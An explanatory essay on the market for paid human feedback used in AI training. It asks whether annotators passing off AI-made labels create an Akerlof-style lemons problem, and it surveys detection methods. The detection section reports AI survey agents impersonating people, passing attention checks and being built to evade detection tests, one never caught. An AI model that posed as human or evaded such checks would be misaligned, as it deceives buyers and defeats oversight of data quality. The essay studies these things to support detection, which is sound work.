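# Whether a lemons problem in paid human feedback corrupts alignment training data

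## What is bought when people are paid to judge AI output

Developers of AI models pay people to compare, grade and write model outputs, and use the results to train and test their models. The best-known form of this practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. A language model trained only on internet text continues the text it is given instead of holding a conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The output begins with George W. Bush, then covers state governors, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers fix this in a later phase called post-training, much of which depends on someone deciding which of a model's answers are good.

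Human feedback often comes from annotators, people paid to compare, grade, label or write material for AI developers and researchers. These buyers usually find annotators through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them and sells their work. Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to figures from The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $400 million over those six months. China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

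Some annotators hand the work to an AI model, and buyers often cannot tell. If buyers pay the same for careful work and imitations of it, careful annotators have a reason to leave. Economists call this a lemons problem. How serious it would be depends on what the buyer is paying for.

### The products

The simplest product is the pairwise comparison. An annotator reads a prompt and two model answers and picks the better answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Buyers like comparisons because judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that people can reliably say which of two poems is better long before they can write the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost every developer then reduces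 the scale to "chosen" and "rejected".

Annotators also grade single answers, often from 1 to 5, and write critiques that explain the grade. They may instead write example answers themselves, which the developer trains the model to imitate in a step called supervised fine-tuning.

A more recent product is the grading rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. An AI model can then use the list to mark any number of answers. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), software can check whether code runs, but no objective test exists for good financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what makes them good. One writer in the feature, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people spent hours on each task, inventing a user request, writing an ideal reply, and listing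 in detail what made the reply ideal.

Evaluation sets are questions with answers or criteria attached, which buyers use to measure a model. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, demand has shifted from labels towards whole tasks, simulated software environments and the automatic checkers that go with them. A record of one complete office task can sell for about 10,000 yuan.

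Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers who will teach and grade models. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes Kenyan annotators earning as little as $2 an hour.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord about leaving a flat early. The developer has the model write two drafts. Draft A is short and polite; draft B is longer and cites the tenancy clause. An annotator reads both and clicks A.

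The click joins thousands of others in a data set, and the developer uses the set to train a reward model: a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a prediction of how well people would like that answer. To connect numbers with clicks, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

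Here r(A) is the reward, the score the reward model gives answer A for this prompt. The score has no unit and no natural zero. Adding five to both answers' scores doesn't change the predicted preference, because only the gap between them enters the formula. A gap of 0 means an even chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training corrects the reward model's bad predictions. If the model initially scores draft A at 0.2 and draft B at 0.7, the formula gives A a 38% chance of winning. The annotator chose A, so training raises A's score slightly and lowers B's. Over many labels, the scores settle where the predictions match annotators' choices. If 70 out of 100 annotators would choose A, its score settles about 0.85 above B's, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30.

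That one number combines many factors without separating them. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the screen layout.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model replaces the annotators at this stage, so if their labels contain a systematic mistake, training pushes the language model towards it. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains in a guide for researchers. The labels matter just as much with this method.

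### From buyer to annotator

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI rating project in unusual detail, drawing on leaked instruction guides, chat channels and the rating system itself. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of what the user has asked before. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. According to one guide, the style of replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors are also meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human, and it is hard to imagine an answer key for any of these judgments.

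There can be several layers between OpenAI and the person at the dashboard. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a follow-up that covered various OpenAI projects, Cox (2026) found that two of the contractors worked for Mercor and that a single project can include more than ten thousand people. Some of those people are reviewers, contractors who check other contractors' work. Katya's tasks also went on to reviewers. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client".

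Such secrecy is common. Privacy International reports that Kenyan annotators on a platform called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a vendor whose clients included OpenAI and Meta. A vendor may also buy from other vendors. A second Huxiu article, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the delivery was careful annotation and the other 95% was padding, which a buyer who checked only the start of the file would presumably have missed.

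In the typical contract Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, the buyer and vendor agree on pages of instructions and the work arrives in batches. The buyer throws out much of the early work while both sides figure out what the buyer wants.

### How much developers still rely on people

Developers can now get preference labels from an AI model instead of people, by showing it a prompt and two answers and asking which answer is better. This method is called AI feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label costs less than a cent. Human labels therefore cost at least a hundred times as much, which raises the question of why developers still buy them.

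Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of the same course that AI-generated text "has largely won" for written model answers. For preference labels, AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback in academic studies, yet the leading developers guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Evaluations use AI graders heavily, but someone still has to check those graders against human judgement.

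Exact proportions are not public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on human feedback and that one major provider uses AI feedback, but notes that there is little transparency about either. That provider is evidently Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers against a set of written principles. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Mercor's revenue grew 70% in a year, which suggests that developers are still paying for human judgement. That figure covers rubrics and evaluations as well as comparisons, so it is weak evidence about preference labels in particular.

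Lambert also cites research in which the best results came from sending most comparisons to an AI model and the hard ones to people. If developers work this way, AI use by annotators does more damage than you would expect from the averages, because people receive only the comparisons for which the developer has already decided that a model's opinion isn't good enough.

### Why the buyer cannot see the quality

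Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapt the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying the gap r(A) − r(B) by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the annotator's effort. The buyer sees which answer the annotator picks but not the effort behind the choice. When the gap is 2, an annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time at full effort, 73% at half effort and 50% at zero effort.

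If the task is to label an image of a cat, the buyer can check the work from the clicks alone, because "dog" is wrong. Many comparisons of text have no right answer, and careful people disagree about them. Suppose again that 70% of careful annotators prefer A. Two of them working separately will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who flips a coin will agree with a careful annotator 50% of the time. Because the difference is only eight percentage points, a buyer who wants to catch four in five coin-flippers while wrongly flagging one in twenty honest annotators would need a second, careful label on about 240 such comparisons for every annotator. At $1 to $10 a label, that costs $240 to $2,400 per annotator. Easier comparisons would reduce the number needed, but they are also the ones for which the buyer least needs a person.

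Preference labels make the problem worse because they leave so little to inspect. A reviewer can check a written answer's facts, style, and mistakes, but a preference label is one click, and a click after ten minutes of thought looks the same in the data set as a click after two seconds. A vendor can record the time, but time spent with a page open is weak evidence of reading. Review is also of limited help, because a reviewer who would have chosen B can't tell whether an annotator who chose A was careless or is one of the 70% who prefer A.

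The buyer also can't judge an annotator by waiting to see how the trained model turns out. Liu and colleagues point out that post-training mixes data from many sources, human and AI, so the model's performance reveals nothing about any one annotator. Vendors are easier to judge. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers now run ablations, in which they train with and without one vendor's data, and permanently drop vendors whose data do not help. This limits how long a bad vendor can survive. But an ablation evaluates a whole delivery, so a careful annotator who contributed to a bad one loses the work along with everyone else.

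### Three ways for a label to be bad

One contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and at other times picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Other contractors had an AI model do the work. The 70/30 comparison shows how much these problems differ for the buyer.

| Source of the label | Answer chosen | Agreement with a careful annotator |
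| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful annotator | A, 70% of the time | 58% |
| Careless annotator | A, 50% of the time | 50% |
| Saboteur | always B | 30% |
| AI model that shares the majority's taste | always A | 70% |
| AI model that does not | always B | 30% |

Careless labels add noise. If a fifth of the labels on this comparison are random, A's share drops from 70% to 66% and the gap that the reward model learns shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. A still wins, and more labels will make the estimate more precise. Deliberately wrong labels do more harm per label because they push in one direction. If a fifth of the labels come from saboteurs, the gap falls to 0.24. But saboteurs are easy to find because they disagree with careful colleagues 70% of the time.

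AI-made labels, which an annotator sells as human work but an AI model wholly or mostly produced, behave differently from both. When the model's choices match the majority's taste, its labels agree with careful annotators more often than careful annotators agree with one another, so a buyer who ranks annotators by agreement will put the AI user at the top. When the model's choices differ from the majority's taste, the errors run in the same direction for every annotator who uses that model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias that all the labels share.

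A buyer who pays for a human label and gets an AI-made one also overpays, since the model's opinion was available for less than a cent. The extra dollar or ten dollars is meant to buy added human information, which is whatever the buyer learns from a human label beyond what an available AI model would have supplied. An AI-made label contains little or none of it, even when the label is correct.

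## How hidden quality can drive careful annotators out

A buyer who keeps receiving AI-made labels may lose careful annotators as well as money, because a buyer who expects imitations won't pay those annotators enough to stay. The argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its main example. When Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2001, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

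### Used cars

Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but a stranger looking at it does not. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of lemons are willing to sell at that price, but it is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. Most of the cars on sale are then lemons, so buyers lower their offers.

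With many grades of car, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth only 0.56 to buyers. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars sell.

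This problem arises because sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Akerlof shows that the used cars in his model would sell if their owners were as unsure about them as buyers are. Annotators who use AI know that they did, but the buyer of their feedback may not.

Akerlof also argues that dishonesty costs more than the money cheated buyers lose, because it also prevents honest sales that would have benefited both sides.

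### A batch of labels

Suppose a careful batch of comparisons is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the annotator $10, counting time, attention and whatever the annotator could have earned elsewhere. An AI-made batch is worth $3 to the buyer and costs the annotator $1. The buyer can't tell them apart but knows that a share q of the batches is careful. The most the buyer will pay for a batch is its average worth:

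15q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 12q

Careful annotators stay only if the buyer pays at least $10 a batch, which requires the share of careful batches, q, to be at least 7/12, or about 58%. When 70% of batches are careful, the buyer pays up to $11.40. At that price, a careful annotator makes a profit of $1.40 a batch and an AI user makes $10.40. When only half are careful, the buyer pays at most $9, so careful annotators lose at least $1 a batch and leave. Only AI-made batches remain, and the price falls to $3.

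Each careful batch would have produced $5 more in value than it cost. With 50 careful annotators gone, $250 of value per round disappears. Even the annotators who use AI are worse off, since their profit drops from $8 a batch to $2.

The 58% threshold depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the buyer pays the full value of the work. A buyer who wants to keep $2 a batch needs 75% of batches to be done carefully. The second is that an AI-made batch is worth $3, which is reasonable if the annotator adds something, such as correcting the model's worst mistakes. But if the buyer could get the same labels from the same model for a few cents, the batch is worth almost nothing. The threshold then rises to 67%, and once the careful annotators leave, the buyer has no reason to buy.

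Real annotators also differ in how much careful work costs them, which allows the kind of unravelling Akerlof described. Suppose 75 careful annotators each sell one batch, which costs $8 to produce for 25 of them, $10 for another 25 and $12 for the rest. Another 25 annotators use AI and also sell one batch each, so three-quarters of the batches are careful. The price is $12, which covers even the highest cost, so everyone stays. Then 15 more AI users join.

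| Who is selling | Careful share | Most the buyer will pay | Who leaves next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 careful, 40 AI users | 65% | $10.83 | the 25 with costs of $12 |
| 50 careful, 40 AI users | 56% | $9.67 | the 25 with costs of $10 |
| 25 careful, 40 AI users | 38% | $7.62 | the 25 with costs of $8 |
| 40 AI users | 0% | $3.00 | nobody |

Fifteen newcomers have driven out 75 careful annotators.

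All of this assumes that the buyer estimates q roughly correctly. A buyer who believes that 90% of batches are careful will pay up to $13.80 even if the real figure is 30%, so the careful annotators stay and the buyer overpays for poor data. Careful annotators start to leave when buyers discover the real figure or become suspicious, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

### When the same person can do either

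In adverse selection, the seller's type or quality is hidden before the deal, as with a used car that is already good or bad when it goes on sale. In moral hazard, the buyer can't see the seller's effort after the deal. An annotator can decide how much effort to put into each batch. The model by Liu and colleagues treats annotation as moral hazard because it assumes this effort is unseen.

Under moral hazard there is no 58% threshold. At a flat price p, an annotator earns p − 10 from careful work and p − 1 from using AI, so using AI earns $9 more at any price. Every annotator who cares only about money will use AI, including those who would do excellent work if the buyer could observe its quality. A buyer who understands this offers $3, even if no annotator is a "bad type".

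It also follows that raising pay alone does not improve the work. Research on crowd work, in which many people do small online tasks, offers some support. Kingsley, Gray and Suri's *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* starts from the puzzle that earlier studies had found no improvement in quality when pay went up. The evidence is mixed, though. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, by Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), cites several studies in support of the common view that higher pay brings more effort.

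Many people turn down the extra $9 because they would feel dishonest, enjoy the work, or fear being caught. They are the careful annotators in the earlier calculation, where q is the share of people who refuse the shortcut. The two problems then make each other worse. Moral hazard lowers q, the price falls, and the people who would not cheat leave, which lowers q further.

Santy and colleagues think the share of annotators who refuse to cut corners can shrink. They argue that people lose interest in the task itself and work for speed when a platform splits work into tiny, repetitive pieces and pays for each one. They rely partly on a classic experiment in which preschool children who had expected a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time. Professional annotators may not react like preschoolers, but boredom would make careful work harder.

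Adverse selection best describes the problem in recruitment, especially on open platforms, because the buyer doesn't know whether an applicant is a lawyer or someone who will ask a model about the law. Moral hazard describes the problem after a vendor has checked an annotator's identity and credentials, since a real lawyer can also paste tasks into a chatbot after a long evening of work. Better recruitment can therefore solve the first problem without solving the second.

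### The argument on Mechanical Turk

In 2010 Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, applied Akerlof's argument to paid online work. He argued that Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and lets buyers post small tasks for anonymous workers at prices from a cent to a few dollars, had become a market for lemons. As Giberson (2011) summarises his reasoning, buyers could not tell high effort from low, so they paid for average effort, which was too little to keep the good workers.

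In a later post, *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?*, Ipeirotis (2011) considered the objection that pay for good workers ought to rise as buyers learn who is good. He asked why many of them were still earning a dollar an hour or less.

Ipeirotis began by calculating how much a good worker is worth. If workers answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides, it takes 13 workers who are right 80% of the time to match the accuracy of one who is right 99% of the time. At $1 an hour each, the 13 cost $13 an hour. An established buyer who has already identified a worker who is 99% accurate can pay that person $4 an hour, four times the going rate, and still save about 70%.

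A new buyer doesn't know which workers are good. Offering $4 attracts both the good workers and the 80% workers, so the new buyer still needs 13 people per question and pays $52. Akerlof described a similar problem for lenders in India, where a middleman who undercut the village moneylender without knowing the borrowers would attract the bad risks and lose money. Good workers therefore stay with the buyers who know them, in what Ipeirotis called "golden cages", where they earn more than the crowd but much less than they are worth.

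In this account, unlike Akerlof's, good workers stay but earn too little, and established buyers profit from knowing which workers are good. Ipeirotis admits that the wage figures are invented, but the logic doesn't depend on them.

Ipeirotis's ratio of thirteen mediocre workers to one excellent worker holds only if the mediocre workers make different mistakes. Annotators who use the same AI model share its mistakes, so a careful annotator is worth more than the ratio implies.

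Later writers noticed that workers also have trouble judging buyers. *Boomerang* (2019), which proposes a rating system for crowd work, describes uncertainty on both sides of the market. On Mechanical Turk, a buyer could keep the work without paying for it. In an experiment reported in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015), a worker who dealt only with well-regarded employers earned 40% more. Bad buyers make the lemons problem worse because a careful annotator loses $10 of effort when a buyer unfairly refuses to pay, while an annotator who uses AI loses only $1.

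### Do the conditions hold?

The pure form of the argument holds only in a market with a single price and no reputations, repeat trade or inspection. Paid annotation in 2026 only partly meets each of these conditions.

The market clearly has no single price. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board compiled from advertisements by the platforms it tracks, compares rates for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance the ratio was 12.5, with a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of that gap must reflect different jobs within a broad category. But the lemons argument requires only a single price among people whose work the buyer can't tell apart, and that often exists inside a project. For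 example, a project might pay every annotator $21 an hour, however careful they are.

Mechanical Turk shows buyers what share of a worker's past tasks other buyers approved, but this record can be a poor guide to quality. *A panel for lemons?* (2019), which draws on five studies with 1,875 workers, examines how over-generous ratings make it less informative.

In a randomised trial, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) hired people on Mechanical Turk to write difficult reading-comprehension questions. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and 1,000 approved tasks, and aimed to pay at least $15 an hour. They also asked one group to explain the reasoning behind each question. A substantial proportion of the explanations were duplicates, or trivial remarks that had little to do with the question. Near-perfect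 records and decent pay did not prevent shortcuts, even before ChatGPT made them easier.

Contractors who work through vendors also have trouble carrying their reputation to new jobs. An annotator who knows the buyer only as "the client" cannot easily give that buyer as a reference.

Annotators who expect repeat work risk losing future profit if they cheat. At a price of $12, a careful batch earns the annotator $2 in profit and an AI-made batch earns $11. The extra $9 equals the profit on four and a half careful batches. If cheating always led to dismissal, an annotator who expected five more batches would earn more by staying honest. If the buyer caught only one AI-made batch in ten, the annotator would need to expect 45 more batches.

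Many projects don't last long enough to support such expectations. Katya, the writer in the Phoenix feature, had been working for two days when Mercor paused her first project, and managers cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

The relationship with the vendor can last longer. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the same feature. It paid contractors roughly $400 million in the first half of 2026, which averages around $500 a week each. Workers therefore have reason to fear a ban, provided that the vendor catches people and bans them. Crowd workers were more transient, but many stayed for months. EAAMO's *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), a set of seminar notes, puts the active workforce of Mechanical Turk at about 10,000 a month, of whom about half were replaced within six months.

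Inspection can work if the inspectors know more than the people they inspect. In another arm of the trial by Nangia and colleagues, experts graded the workers' questions over several rounds, sent comments and kept the best writers. The researchers measured difficulty by how far people's accuracy exceeded a language model's on questions where all the human checkers agreed. People led by 7.0 percentage points on questions written without intervention and by 13.9 points on those from the expert-graded group. The price per question rose from $1.75 to $3.76, because the researchers discarded the work done in training. When crowd workers did most of the grading instead, the price was $5 and the lead was only 9.7 points.

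However, a reading-comprehension question gives an inspector far more evidence of quality than a preference label does. The lemons argument therefore applies most strongly to short projects that pay strangers a flat rate for clicks. It is weaker where a vendor knows its annotators well and they produce written work that an expert can check.

### The vendor as a second seller

Most large buyers deal with a vendor, which can monitor annotators more closely than they can by recording how long annotators take, comparing their work across projects and running monitoring software on their computers. The vendor could act as what Akerlof calls a merchant, making a living by identifying good merchandise and guaranteeing it to buyers who can't judge it themselves. It could also use what it knows to pass off poor work as good.

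In the earlier example, a buyer believes that 80% of a vendor's batches are careful and pays $12.60 per batch, or $1,260 for a hundred. The vendor finds that only half are careful, which makes the delivery worth $900, so the vendor gains $360 by not telling the buyer.

Suppose the vendor instead replaces the 50 AI-made batches, spending an extra $500 on pay and raising the value of the delivery to $1,500. If the buyer could see the improvement, the vendor would keep $1,000 after the extra pay, compared with $900 for an honestly labelled mixed delivery. But the price stays at $1,260 if the buyer can't see it, so the vendor gets no return on the $500. A vendor's reward for policing its annotators therefore depends on whether buyers can recognise the result.

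Economic theory gives a reason to expect more vendors to disclose their quality than this suggests. Lecture notes from MIT describe the lemons principle and the "full disclosure principle" as rough opposites. Under the latter, if vendors can easily prove their quality, the best vendor will do so. Buyers then assume that the silent ones are worse than average, which gives the next-best vendor a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. This depends on proof, because a vendor whose labels are only 50% human can claim 95% as easily as a vendor for which that figure is true.

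Evidence from Scale AI suggests that a vendor can know about bad work in detail. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal Scale documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that produced training data for Google and was meant to employ experts in relevant fields. According to Futurism's account of the documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models. Someone at Scale knew enough to record this, but that does not establish that Scale hid it from Google. The record is equally consistent with an attempt to clean up the programme.

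Other vendors try to sell quality. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI after working at Google, Twitter and Facebook and being dismayed by the mislabelled data they got from vendors Chen called "body shops". According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, Surge recruited more selectively than Scale, controlled quality more tightly and paid better, at around $30 an hour. This resembles Akerlof's account of brand names, which let customers retaliate for poor quality by buying elsewhere.

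Vendors have more to lose from retaliation than annotators do, since one large buyer can be worth millions. But buyers also leave for reasons unrelated to quality, which makes a good record less valuable. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI phased out its work with Scale in June 2025, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. OpenAI said Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data and that it was already winding down the work.

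### Pay and departures

If a lemons problem were well advanced, pay should be falling and careful annotators should be leaving. Some reports from 2025 fit this pattern. On 11 November, Mercor told contractors it was ending Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. It soon offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to Ngo (2025) in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Business Insider, which broke the story, described pay as dropping across the industry's major firms. Contractors at Scale AI complained of pay cuts, long unpaid training and less work, and Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* found that they were increasingly leaving the platform.

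Both cases can be explained without a lemons problem. Scale had just lost business from OpenAI and Google, so it had less work to offer. Mercor offered similar work to the same people at 24% less. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, it justified the cut with steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours, and didn't cite poor quality. A firm has a reason to offer lower pay if it expects people to accept it, whatever it thinks of their work. Departures would support the lemons argument if the people who left were more careful than those who stayed, but interviews with five current and former contractors can't establish that.

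A weak job market may hold back a lemons problem. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. People with few alternatives give up less by staying, so careful work costs them less. If that cost is $8 a batch instead of $10, the share of careful batches needed to keep the market going falls from 58% to 42%. Annotators can then be careful despite low pay, and pay can fall without any change in quality.

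PYMNTS found advertisements offering lawyers $400 an hour, which seems too high for a market that has collapsed to the price of AI output. In early December 2026 the median advertised rate was $50 an hour, with typical rates between $35 and $150, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). These figures show that expert pay is high, but they don't show that it is rising. Even if average pay rose, the cause could be that buyers were hiring more lawyers and fewer generalists, with each group's pay unchanged.

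High pay doesn't rule out AI use either. A lawyer who uses a model to do an hour's work in five minutes keeps nearly all of the $400, which is far more tempting than the $9 in the example. The advertised rate reflects the value a buyer expects from the work, and a buyer who hasn't noticed the AI use would offer the same rate.

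## How AI use is detected, and how often detection errs

A buyer who suspects that annotators are using AI can examine their writing, set trick questions, record how they type, or ask them. All of these checks miss some AI users and flag some honest annotators. A check's detection rate is the share of AI users it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest annotators it flags. Some popular checks flag honest annotators more often than they flag AI users.

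### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores a passage for how likely it is that an AI model wrote it. Some classifiers learn from large collections of human and AI writing. Others, such as GPTZero, measure how predictable the words are and how much that varies through the text. The user sets a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

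The best commercial classifiers do very well on ordinary AI text. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words that established writers had published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models wrote from a simple request. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) also found that Pangram made almost no errors on 1,992 human passages and their AI counterparts, though an open-source classifier did little better than chance.

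Even with no false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because the passages came from only 99 writers. Missed AI text is a bigger problem. When a model imitated a particular author, the three classifiers missed 10% to 18% of its passages, and 24% to 29% of its scientific passages. Buyers of expert critiques would probably see miss rates closer to those for scientific writing.

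Studies disagree on how well detectors catch AI text that software has rewritten to disguise it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most of the text after one such tool had altered it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), fewer than 4% of disguised passages remained detectable. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and disguising tools to keep adapting to each other, so a buyer can't rely on last year's error rates.

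Detectors' accuracy also depends on a text's length and language. Jabarian and Imas consider GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts under 50 words, which rules out many of the comments annotators attach to their ratings. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) measured false positive rates on Arabic articles of 8% for Originality.ai and 38% for ZeroGPT, another commercial classifier.

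Text that a person writes and a model then edits is harder to classify, partly because it isn't clear which category it belongs in. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot could have written. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but after an AI model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. An annotator who writes a critique and asks a model to tidy the grammar has still supplied the judgement the buyer is paying for, but a classifier may not distinguish that annotator from one who never read the answers.

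Two good classifiers can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had flagged. The classifiers disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram flagged.

### Human readers

Many annotation projects already employ reviewers, but most people are bad at recognising AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI model had written a self-description. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. Readers of poems did slightly worse, at 46.6%.

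Experience with student writing helps only a little in recognising AI text. In a study by Fiedler and Döpke, included in the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. If reviewers performed like these lecturers, they would catch 57% of AI users and wrongly accuse 36% of honest annotators.

Some readers are much better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites evidence that people who use AI models for writing every day accurately identify AI-written non-fiction and can point to the wording that gives it away. It is less clear whether others can learn to do this. In one study of text from GPT-3, an early model, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. But *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that Czech speakers improved when told immediately whether each guess was right.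 Their task was easier than a reviewer's, because they saw one human and one AI text side by side and had to say which was which.

### Attention checks and hidden tests

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Survey researchers devised these checks to catch people who click without reading, but an AI model can pass them because it processes the full text of each question.

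In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested attention checks on an AI agent that completes whole surveys by itself. The agent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Westwood gave it a new identity for each run, with an age, education, income and home state, and it remembered its earlier answers. It took 20 types of attention check 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time.

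Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for AI models but too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of them. Its answers to general-knowledge questions varied with its assigned education. It named 95.5% of state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school.

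People fail attention checks more often than AI agents do. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, between 37% and 48% of participants missed at least one of six checks. At the error rate Westwood measured, about 1% of agents would miss one. Suppose a buyer recruits 900 people and 100 agents and rejects everyone who misses a check. If 40% of the people miss one, 540 people and 99 agents remain, which raises the agents' share from 10% to about 15%. The check may still be worthwhile, because some of the rejected people were careless.

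Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates distinct risks. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood's experiment shows only that an agent can pass, not how many agents are taking surveys. Less specialised agents may also do worse than Westwood's. In Prolific's own test, described in Gordon's *Authenticity checks* (2026), attention checks flagged 32% of agent runs and 14% of people.

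Newer tests look for ways in which AI behaves differently from people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others flagged more than 16% of the people. Five worked well: one analysed typing, one set tasks beyond most people's ability, two hid instructions that only a program would read, and the last was reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector. Together, these five flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent given simple instructions to avoid detection. They also caught all six agents built to escape detection by outside experts who didn't know what the tests were.

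Another expert, who did know the tests, built an agent that was never caught. It is therefore important to keep tests secret, which is presumably harder in an annotation project, where thousands of people may see the same tests for months and discuss them in chat channels.

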